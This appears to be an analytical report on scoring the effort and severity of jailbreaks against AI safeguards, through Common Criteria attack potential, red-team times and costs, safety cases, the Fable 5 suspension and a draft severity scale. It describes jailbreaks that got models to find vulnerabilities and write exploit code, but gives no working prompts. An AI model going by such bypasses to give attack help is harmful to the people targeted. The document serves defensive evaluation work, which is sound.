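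The sum can still overstate the difficulty for someone who merely copies a jailbreak. Adding the phases makes sense for a group that has to do both, but an attacker who waits for a public jailbreak only has to repeat it, which accounts for 2 of the 17 points in the table. Anthropic considered copying a public jailbreak the most likely route to misuse of its ASL-3 models, so a developer in its position would learn more from the two subtotals than from their sum. ENISA acknowledges that finders don't always share their attacks, especially when rival criminal groups want to profit from them.

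Some specialists doubt that the smartcard method suits other products. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a presentation to an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, O'Donoghue (2026) complains that because few alternatives exist, people use the method where its designers never intended. Many connected devices have unique keys, so breaking one does little damage unless the attacker finds an easy way to break the rest, which O'Donoghue considers catastrophic. The same concern applies to jailbreaks, and it is a reason to show how much effort it takes to repeat an attack.

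### Which factors carry over to AI models

Elapsed time is the factor that applies most directly to AI safeguards, since red-teamers can record their hours. But the general scale gives 0 points to any attack that takes under a day, so the five-hour and ten-minute bypasses that FAR.AI's speaker described would score the same for time. The smartcard scale separates attacks of under an hour from those of under a day, and a scale for AI would probably need several more steps below one day.

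Expertise can also be scored for attacks on AI models, but misusing a model can require skill both in jailbreaking and in a field such as virology. When an attack needs several kinds of expertise, evaluators by default score only the highest level. An attack that needs experts in both fields could count as needing multiple experts, which adds just 2 points. This seems low for biological misuse, where people with both kinds of skill may be much rarer than people with either.

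Knowledge of the product corresponds to what attackers know about the classifiers, the monitoring and the model. Equipment corresponds to software and computing power, but most people can attack a hosted model with an ordinary computer. ENISA classifies equipment costing up to €10,000, including a high-end graphics card, as standard, so equipment would often score 0. ENISA also puts prices only on equipment, so the score would leave out any money an attacker might spend on a finished jailbreak.

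For window of opportunity, an account is the closest equivalent to a copy of the product. O'Donoghue considers the number of copies mainly relevant to physical attacks that destroy chips and largely irrelevant to remote attacks, but AI services may be an exception, because a banned account is lost much like a destroyed chip. Under the general method, an attack that needs five accounts counts as easy access and scores 1 point. The "none" level would be harder for an AI developer to claim, because Common Criteria allows it where regular patrols would catch an intruder before the attack finished, but not where the attacker can reach the product over a network.

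The smartcard variant also covers tests on specially prepared products, which ENISA calls "open samples". This is useful for AI because red-teamers may work with some safeguards switched off. The evaluator calculates one score for an attacker without open samples, and another for the work actually done plus points for how hard the samples would be to obtain. The final score is normally the lower one. A tester who found a jailbreak in a week with account bans disabled would therefore also have to estimate how long it would take with bans in force.

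### What the score leaves out

The table has no row for the number of requests an attacker can send. Common Criteria sometimes converts a limit on attempts into time, as in its example of a system with 5,026 possible pass numbers that allows 60 guesses an hour. Finding the right number takes about 42 hours on average. A layman can do this within days, and the attack scores 1 point. The conversion works because the system limits how fast attackers can guess. An attacker who automates requests to a model may be able to send thousands in an afternoon, which would score no points for time. The limit may instead be how many requests the developer tolerates before suspending the account.

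*A Modified Drake Equation for Assessing Adversarial Risk to Machine Learning Models* (2021) treats these limits separately. The paper adapts an equation for estimating the number of detectable alien civilisations. It describes the number of requests a service accepts as one line of defence, and how long an attacker can keep querying without consequence as another. An AI version of the table could likewise include a row for requests if developers measured how many an attacker can make before monitoring intervenes.

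The score also omits the success rate. Common Criteria leaves reliance on unlikely chance events out of its basic model, although evaluators can cite it to justify a different rating. If a jailbreak works on 2 per cent of independent attempts, an attacker needs 35 attempts for a better than even chance of success. If the developer suspends accounts after ten failures, the attacker needs at most four accounts for those attempts, so access is still easy and scores 1 point. A jailbreak that works every time might score 0 for access. If all the attempts fit into a day, this difference in reliability would change the total by at most one point.

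Researchers who assess AI risk often start from the success rate instead. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines a safeguard's effectiveness as the proportion by which it reduces the attack success rate. In an Anthropic experiment, a classifier cut that rate from 11 to 0.53 per cent, which is an effectiveness of about 95 per cent. But this figure depends on which attacks the testers tried, and it doesn't show how much work a successful attack required. A classification of residual vulnerabilities needs to measure both the success rate and the effort.

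Common Criteria gives some guidance on scoring attacks that only partly succeed. If an experiment reveals a few bits of a secret key, the evaluator has to include the effort of obtaining the rest. By analogy, if a narrow jailbreak unblocks one answer in a project that needs dozens, the score should cover the whole project. Effort is still a poor measure of the harm that follows, and how to assess that harm is one of the questions behind the later Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale.

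The help that attackers get from AI is the hardest omission to fix, although existing rules can account for some of it. Common Criteria recognises that free tools can let people with little expertise carry out attacks that once required experts, and a publicly available AI agent might count as such a tool. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a new topic in estimating the time needed to attack software. *Graph of Effort* (2025) proposes scoring how easily attackers could use AI in an attack. The scorer first checks whether ready-made AI tools exist and, if they don't, whether attackers could train their own model from ready-made data. However, the method assumes that attackers have broad knowledge of AI and all the resources they need, so it can't show whether a novice could do the same.

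An attacker may use the target language model itself as a tool. A more capable model may be better at writing and improving jailbreaks, including jailbreaks of its own safeguards, so an evaluator who used only older models to write attacks during testing could overestimate the effort an attack would need after release.

### Attempts to apply the method to AI

No published work found so far uses the attack potential table to score a language model's safeguards. The closest proposal is ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), a talk given on 1 October at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome. It proposes a Common Criteria evaluation for machine-learning systems in general, based on a protection profile (a reusable set of security requirements for a type of product). Evaluators would still need a way to score attacks on the many kinds of system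 the profile covers.

The description of another session, ICCC's *Panel Discussion*, suggests that current evaluation methods might not fully measure the security of AI systems. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a review of recurring failures in Common Criteria evaluations, lists AI-enabled systems and continuously updated products as open problems. Many AI services are both, so a developer may change a model or its classifiers before an evaluator has finished scoring the attacks on them.

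*SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on the cameras of autonomous vehicles, uses an automotive version of the points to rate how feasible the attacks are. It leaves out elapsed time because most of the attacks exploit characteristics of the hardware, which would distort what this factor means. The review shows that researchers can apply the method to a system that relies on machine learning, but only without elapsed time, the factor that seems most useful for jailbreaks.

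### Whether the points can be added

Common Criteria describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for different technologies. The total score is a convention, useful mainly because evaluators have to state their assumptions in a form that others can dispute. Under ENISA's procedure, evaluators must justify each value, the developer can challenge the score, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. An AI developer that scored its own safeguards would not be subject to this check.

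Adding the points treats different kinds of effort as interchangeable. Suppose two attacks need only public information and unlimited access. One takes an amateur three months with standard equipment, and the other takes an expert one day with specialised tools. Both score 10, so the developer can't tell from the total which kind of attacker to worry about. A patient biology graduate could manage the slow attack but perhaps not the fast one, while a busy expert might be willing to attempt only the fast one.

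Treating the factors this way is partly justified, because attackers can often substitute one resource for another. Common Criteria notes that expertise or equipment may replace time, and tells evaluators to use the less expensive combination. But substitution has limits. In the earlier example of the graduate who ran out of accounts, another three months made no difference.

Adding points would also make sense if every point reduced the number of capable attackers by the same proportion. If one person in ten has the necessary skill, one in ten has the equipment, and the two are independent, one in a hundred has both. Adding points would then amount to multiplying these fractions. In practice, skill and equipment are not independent, since experts are more likely to own specialised equipment and know how to use it. The sum would partly count the same scarcity twice and make an attack look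 harder than it is.

The time scale is also questionable. Doubling the time from one week to two adds 1 point, from one month to two adds 3, and from two months to four adds 6. Common Criteria gives no derivation for these figures, though patient attackers may become rarer that quickly. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) shows how much such choices can matter in the car industry. In the example values it examines, a change in what experts know can move the scores for time and expertise by up to 16 points. The three bounded ratings are only 14, 6 and 5 points wide, so one new publication could move an attack past an entire rating.

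Common Criteria warns that weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together, because one can help with another. O'Donoghue says that the smartcard method barely considers attacks with several parts. For an AI service with layered safeguards, an evaluator shouldn't score the bypass of each layer separately and add the results, because the total may count the same expert, tools and accounts more than once. ENISA's method scores the complete attack path once.

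Developers can avoid some of these problems by comparing what an attack requires with what an attacker has, one factor at a time. Under Common Criteria, developers can already specify the expertise or equipment they assume attackers have, instead of only naming a band. An AI developer could specify an attacker who is proficient at jailbreaking, has three months and can open ten accounts. A bypass would then be residual if it required more expertise, time or accounts than this attacker had, and the attacker couldn't make up the shortfall with anything else.

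## What red-team testing shows about the effort needed

The usual evidence of how much work a bypass takes is the number of hours red-teamers spend before they succeed. This number means little unless the reader knows who the testers were, what access they had, what they counted as success and which version of the safeguards they attacked.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart. For each model, expert red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak that would make it comply with most of a set of requests about biological misuse. They needed about 10 minutes for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one, roughly a 40-fold increase.

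The testers spent 10 minutes finding and applying an already public vulnerability against the earlier model, while they spent seven hours developing a new jailbreak against the later one. The 10 minutes is therefore close to the time needed to repeat a known attack rather than find a new one. The institute cautions that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or too technical for a novice to use.

Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, calls time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. One difficulty is that, according to Davies, his team has responded with more sophisticated attacks whenever developers have made progress, so an hour of its work in late 2025 probably achieved more than an hour two years earlier. If so, the 40-fold increase understates how much the safeguards improved against an attacker of fixed skill.

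The institute attributes this improvement to what companies spent on defences. It found almost no correlation between a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge and its resistance to attack, so developers can't count on safeguards improving by themselves as models become more capable. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on some companies' latest models and about 30 minutes for others.

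### Tests of the 2026 models

The institute has since broken the safeguards of newer models in similar times. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version.

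OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing by the institute on that model. The testers had partial ("grey-box") knowledge of the safeguards. They could see the exact wording of the policies, the reasoning of the AI monitor, and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. They found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some supported long tasks such as developing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

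Real attackers can't see what these testers saw, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. OpenAI reports no comparison with testers who had only ordinary access, so it is unknown how much longer.

Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for over a month, and OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch. OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one A100 graphics processor for about 80 years. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 per cent without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0 per cent at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.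 The last result applies to a jailbreak OpenAI already knew about, so it is consistent with the institute's finding that others could be found within hours.

The published results look better for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that four private organisations with controlled grey-box access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it unblock behaviour OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the task well. OpenAI's internal testers, who could also see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added measures against them.

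It is hard to say how much more effort it takes to get past Astra's safeguards. OpenAI's account of the jailbreak tests doesn't give the hours spent by human testers, and it reports no round of testing by the AI Security Institute, whose testers had the most success against GPT-5.6. OpenAI says one part of its automated search used 200,000 GPU-hours, but that figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack. OpenAI also says its attacking systems have become more efficient, so GPU-hours, like the hours of a team that keeps learning, are not a stable measure of effort.

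OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous family. OpenAI acknowledges that it designed some of its fixed sets of attacks to defeat earlier models, so the comparison may overstate the improvement.

Anthropic says red-teamers spent thousands of hours testing Claude Fable 5 before its June 2026 launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. No report found so far confirms a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or gives the hours of testing for its successors.

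In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) writes that the testing firm 0DIN found that 11 jailbreak techniques it already knew worked on Fable 5 on the model's first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum, because the model's suspension cut the tests short. This result is compatible with Anthropic's claim, since a jailbreak can work without being universal. The downward trend suggests that known techniques became less useful to attackers.

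### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to pay to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested the models under identical conditions and found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in its weakest domain cost $24.

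The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that an expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as a random one. Neither search found any universal jailbreaks in two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks the expert-guided search found for biological misuse fell from ten to zero, but the number in each of the other four domains stayed the same or rose, so a buyer or regulator who looked only at biology would have wrongly concluded that Grok had become safe.

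FAR.AI found nothing in GPT-5.5, but the AI Security Institute had earlier broken a version of it in six hours. Both results may be right, because the institute developed its own attack and OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards. The $14,000 figure is a minimum only for the kinds of search that FAR.AI ran. It would pay for about 27 hours of expert work at $520 an hour, the rate Anthropic calculated for its top bug bounty, and the institute often broke GPT-5.6 within hours, although it had inside information. If a developer called a GPT-5.6 jailbreak residual because its anticipated attacker has only $10,000, it would be assuming that the attacker searches the way FAR.AI did.

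### What a clean test proves

A test in which nobody succeeds seems to be the strongest evidence that a safeguard works. In 2025, VentureBeat reported on such a test of Anthropic's then-new classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nearly 185 people, offered a reward of up to $15,000, spent roughly 3,000 hours over two months looking for one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none of them found one.

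If we assume that testers have the same small chance *r* of success in every hour, the probability of finding nothing in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). This falls to 5 per cent when *rT* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If *r* were higher than 3/*T*, fewer than 5 per cent of such tests would find nothing, so a test that finds nothing puts a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*T* on the hourly success rate. This result is often called the rule of three.

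After 3,000 hours of testing without a success, the upper bound on the success rate is one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, an attacker who works for 2,000 hours, about a year full-time, would have a chance of 1 − e^(−2), or 86 per cent, of succeeding at least once. The true chance could be far lower, even zero, but the test does not rule out 86 per cent. The table gives the same bound for other combinations.

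| Clean hours of testing | Attacker spends 20 hours | Attacker spends 200 hours | Attacker spends 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 18% | 86% | over 99% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

The bound depends only on the ratio of testing hours to attacker hours. To lower it to 5 per cent for the 2,000-hour attacker, testers would need about 117,000 hours without finding a successful attack, or some 60 people working for a year. A 3,000-hour test can therefore support a claim about an amateur with a few free evenings, but it provides little evidence about a determined group.

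The 2,000 hours can also be split among many people. If 100 hobbyists each spend 20 hours, each has at most a 2 per cent chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is again up to 86 per cent. If that person posts the method online, the others can use it too.

Real attackers do not succeed at the constant rate that the bound assumes. In Anthropic's test, 185 people spent 3,000 hours in total, an average of about 16 hours each. If a universal jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of continuous work, a group of people who mostly give up after 16 will rarely find it, however many hours they add up to, and the bound will be too optimistic. The bound may be too pessimistic if testers try the most promising ideas first, because later hours are then less likely to produce a jailbreak.

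The calculation also treats an hour of testing as equal to an hour of attacking. Experts with grey-box access probably achieve more per hour than most attackers, who also lose time whenever the developer bans an account. But attackers may have tools that the testers lacked. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and no test from 2025 could have included it. An attacker who copies a published jailbreak does no searching, so the testers' rate doesn't predict that attacker's chances of success.

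When testers fail to break a system's safeguards, the result also applies only to the version they attacked. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the version that withstood thousands of hours of attacks was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 per cent and was similarly robust in tests on synthetic data, but those tests are weaker evidence than months of attacks by people competing for a reward.

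Anthropic's test counted a jailbreak as successful only if it answered all ten questions, though an attacker might have needed just three of the answers. Anthropic found that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, so a small share of individual attempts still got through.

A single successful test also gives only a rough estimate of the effort needed. If success came at a constant rate, one jailbreak found after six hours would be consistent with an average time of about 1.6 to 237 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. A developer whose anticipated attacker has 40 hours can't tell from that one result whether the attacker would normally succeed. Repeating the test with several independent teams would narrow the range, but none of the published figures for the 2026 models includes enough separate times to do this.

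### Turning effort into risk

Developers cannot tell from a number of hours, even a precise one, whether a model is safe enough to release. To assess that, they can write a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument can rest solely on the model's inability to do serious harm, but if the model has that ability, it has to rest on the safeguards.

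Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through such an argument for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They follow principles that the AI Security Institute proposed a few months earlier, under which a developer specifies which people and actions the safeguards must stop, describes and evaluates the safeguards, and assembles the evidence into a case. Their attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

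Specialists first write a set of harmful requests like those an attacker would need to make. Each red-teamer then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots how many requests that red-teamer has got answered against the time spent. Partial answers count too, on a scale from 0 for no help to 1 for an answer as good as the unprotected model's. The curve is more informative than the time of the first success because it distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which produces a sudden jump to nearly every request, from narrow jailbreaks, which produce a slow climb.

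Account bans would disrupt this test, so testers who would have been banned keep working, and the developer adds time to their score. A different team determines how much time to add by measuring how long a banned user would need to get a new account.

The developer then feeds the curves into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which combines estimates of how likely a novice is to succeed after a given time and how much time novices are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce risk by making the project take longer, so that more people give up. In the following invented example, 1,000 people a year consider a certain kind of attack, and anyone who persists to the end has a 10 per cent chance of carrying it out.

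| Situation | Months needed | People who persist | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 24 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Unprotected model | 6 | 50 | 5 |
| Safeguards cost a novice 12 months | 18 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Safeguards cost a novice 2 months | 8 | 30 | 3 |

Releasing the model increases risk by 0.2 attacks a year if getting past the safeguards takes a novice a year of work, and by 2.9 if it takes two months. A developer that tolerates an increase of 0.5 could release the model in the first case but would have to strengthen the safeguards in the second.

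In this calculation, a weakness that only the three most persistent people in a thousand can exploit still adds to the estimate. A developer that labeled the same weakness residual, because the anticipated attacker could not exploit it, might stop considering it. Clymer and colleagues also call for the developer to keep testing after release and to act before the estimate reaches its limit.

### Where the inference is weak

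The measured times are in hours, but the safeguards in the example matter only if they delay a novice by months. Seven hours of extra work would not discourage anyone from a six-month project. A safety case based on the AI Security Institute's figure would therefore depend on how much longer a novice takes than an expert. The institute expects novices to take "far longer" but has not published a number, and the ratio is hard to measure because most novices in an experiment would give up long before succeeding.

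The estimate of how long attackers will persist has even less data behind it. Clymer and colleagues rely partly on surveys of specialists, who have very few real cases of attempted mass harm to learn from. In the invented example, the result depends on whether three people or 30 would keep going. Specialists could easily disagree by that much, and red-teaming would not settle the disagreement.

Clymer and colleagues also explicitly assume that red team members are on average more competent than individual novices. That is plausible, but the average matters little when attackers can share their work. A developer has to defend against whichever of thousands of users first finds a jailbreak and publishes it, and that person may be much more skilled than the average tester.

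The hypothetical developer relies on responding quickly to new jailbreaks. It retrains its defences every 24 hours on newly discovered ones, pays people to report others, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice could afford. It must also show that risk would stay below the limit for a month, its assumed response time, even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Relying on a fast response is reasonable if, as Anthropic assumes, attackers need help throughout a long project. It is much less convincing for cyberattacks, where an AI agent might complete the harmful task in an afternoon.

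When skilled testers find a new universal jailbreak in every round and expect to find more, as in the tests of GPT-5.6, the safety case can't rest only on the effort needed to find one. The developer also has to show that it would detect a jailbreak in use and block it before much harm followed. Red-teamers who report their jailbreaks privately don't test this, since a real attacker would try to keep the jailbreak working for as long as possible.

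The example also covers only novices following one path to harm. The developer has to argue separately that the model adds no significant risk in other ways, such as by helping experts. If that argument is wrong, an expert group could exploit a weakness that the developer considers too much work for novices, and the safety case's risk estimate would not include the resulting harm.

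## How the severity of a jailbreak is graded: the Claude Fable 5 dispute and the scale that followed

The number of hours spent testing a safeguard indicates how hard it is to bypass, but not how much harm a bypass could do. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models over a bypass that the company considered trivial. The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure the bypass's severity, and Anthropic has since drafted a scale for this with several other companies.

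### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, so its safeguards were all that kept ordinary users from the model's full hacking ability.

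Amazon researchers soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon apparently told Anthropic before the government. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied largely on unnamed sources, reports that Amazon took its findings to the government on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

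On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

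On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the two sides argued

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its statement on the day of the directive, it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic added that if governments recalled models over findings like this, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones.

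That statement mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities. Anthropic mentioned the exploit code in its account of 30 June, after more than two weeks of investigation. By then it had found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. According to *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, she later argued there had been no bypass, and joined more than 100 other cybersecurity leaders in an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions.

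The government's reasons are known mainly from anonymous officials. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set. Another source complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, saying the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. ITPro reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised broader concerns with officials about what the most advanced models can do.

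Anthropic and the officials were largely arguing about different things. Anthropic was judging the bypass by what it had produced, while the officials seem to have been worried about the abilities behind the safeguard. A technique that has produced only harmless answers might still produce harmful ones if someone asked for them, so the weaker models' results do not fully resolve the government's concern. Testing whether the same technique unlocks tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do would resolve it.

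Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no such abilities. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls, which fits this account. But by then Anthropic had added a new safeguard and promised officials more access to future models, so the decision doesn't show that officials had come to agree with Anthropic about the original bypass.

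### The new classifier

The new safeguard is a classifier that Anthropic trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and Anthropic says the output in the remaining cases is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article by a security practitioner, says that CAISI verified the 99 per cent figure, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought them strong. The figure applies only to the reported technique, not to variants of it.

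The drawback is that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. When Resilient Cyber's author used Fable 5 to look for recent literature on jailbreaks, the classifier intervened and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over the conversation.

Fable 5 sends every request it blocks on cyber grounds to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests, so a user blocked by the new classifier may get much the same answer from it. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the behaviour was harmless, and it suggests that the new classifier did more to settle the dispute than to reduce the risk of a cyberattack.

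### The safety margin

Anthropic explains the Amazon case using the idea of a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. Cybersecurity needs this margin because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
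| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow |

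The margin consists mostly of the low-risk requests that the classifiers block. Blocking them denies defenders some useful help, but it also means that a jailbreak must get further past the classifiers before it produces anything dangerous.

As a simplified example, suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and requests that score 60 or more are harmful. A developer with no margin would block requests from 60 upwards, while one with a wide margin might block from 30. Someone then finds a jailbreak that disguises requests so that they score 25 points lower.

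| Request | Score | Score when disguised | Developer blocks from 60 | Developer blocks from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a known bug | 10 | 0 | Always gets through | Always gets through |
| Find an ordinary vulnerability | 45 | 20 | Always gets through | Gets through only in disguise |
| Build a chain of exploits | 80 | 55 | Gets through only in disguise | Never gets through |

With the margin, the jailbreak gives an attacker only an ordinary vulnerability instead of the chain of exploits. A defender could have obtained that vulnerability without a jailbreak if the developer had been less cautious. A jailbreak that lowered scores by more than 50 points would get all three requests through despite the margin.

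Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only behaviour within the margin, or sometimes ambiguous behaviour just beyond it. The company expects many minor jailbreaks in its models, as well as some narrow jailbreaks that are truly harmful. At the end of June, it considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then to be minor.

### Exploitable, residual or neither

Amazon's technique is hard to call a residual vulnerability, because that label requires an attacker stronger than the one anticipated. By Anthropic's own description, the technique involved little more than asking the model to fix some code, which almost any attacker worth planning against could do. The weakness was therefore an exploitable vulnerability in the Common Criteria sense if it violated a requirement on the safeguard, and otherwise it was not a vulnerability in that sense.

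The safeguard failed if it was required to block everything the classifiers were set to block. Anthropic's view is that it had to block only the harmful requests the margin guards against, so a bypass that stays inside the margin does not violate the requirement. That view is reasonable as long as the boundary between the margin and the harmful requests is fixed beforehand.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not invent the margin as an excuse. On the day of the suspension, it was already reporting user complaints about overly broad safeguards, and a wide margin would produce such complaints. But Anthropic published its detailed list of categories only after the dispute, so outsiders could not have used it in June to check where Amazon's results fell.

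The exploit code makes the case less clear. Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. If the code Amazon obtained belongs in that category, the bypass went beyond the margin and the weakness was exploitable, even though the code was of little use to an attacker who could get it from Haiku 4.5. If the code only demonstrated that a flaw was real, it may count as the routine defensive work that Anthropic says it was. Defenders write such code, for instance to check that a patch works, so its category depends partly on its purpose, which a classifier can't observe.

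Some of the trouble comes from the word "jailbreak". Responding to a separate claim about Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must both bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as sophisticated cyberattacks. Under this definition, a bypass that produces nothing dangerous is not a jailbreak, so a developer can deny that a bypass happened when it means that the bypass was harmless. It is clearer to establish first whether someone got past the safeguard, and then to grade how much it matters.

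### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

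| Axis | What it measures | Scores high | Scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts | Output that existing tools already provide |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | Many different ones | A single vulnerability |
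| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | One prompt, on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Already public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be | Months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential |

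The top score for capability gain is 4. Output quality matters here because an attacker who receives ten supposed vulnerabilities, only one of them real, still needs the expertise to identify it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports an intermediate step on the discoverability scale for techniques that testers could find with standard red-teaming.

Capability gain depends on whether the output helps people who are already good at hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that only a skilled prompter can use, but that finds flaws no human expert would have found, scores high for capability gain and low for ease.

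Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the factor were five, for example, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 125 at CJS-1. A developer that fixed 20 CJS-1 jailbreaks but left one CJS-4 open would then have removed only about 14 per cent of the total danger.

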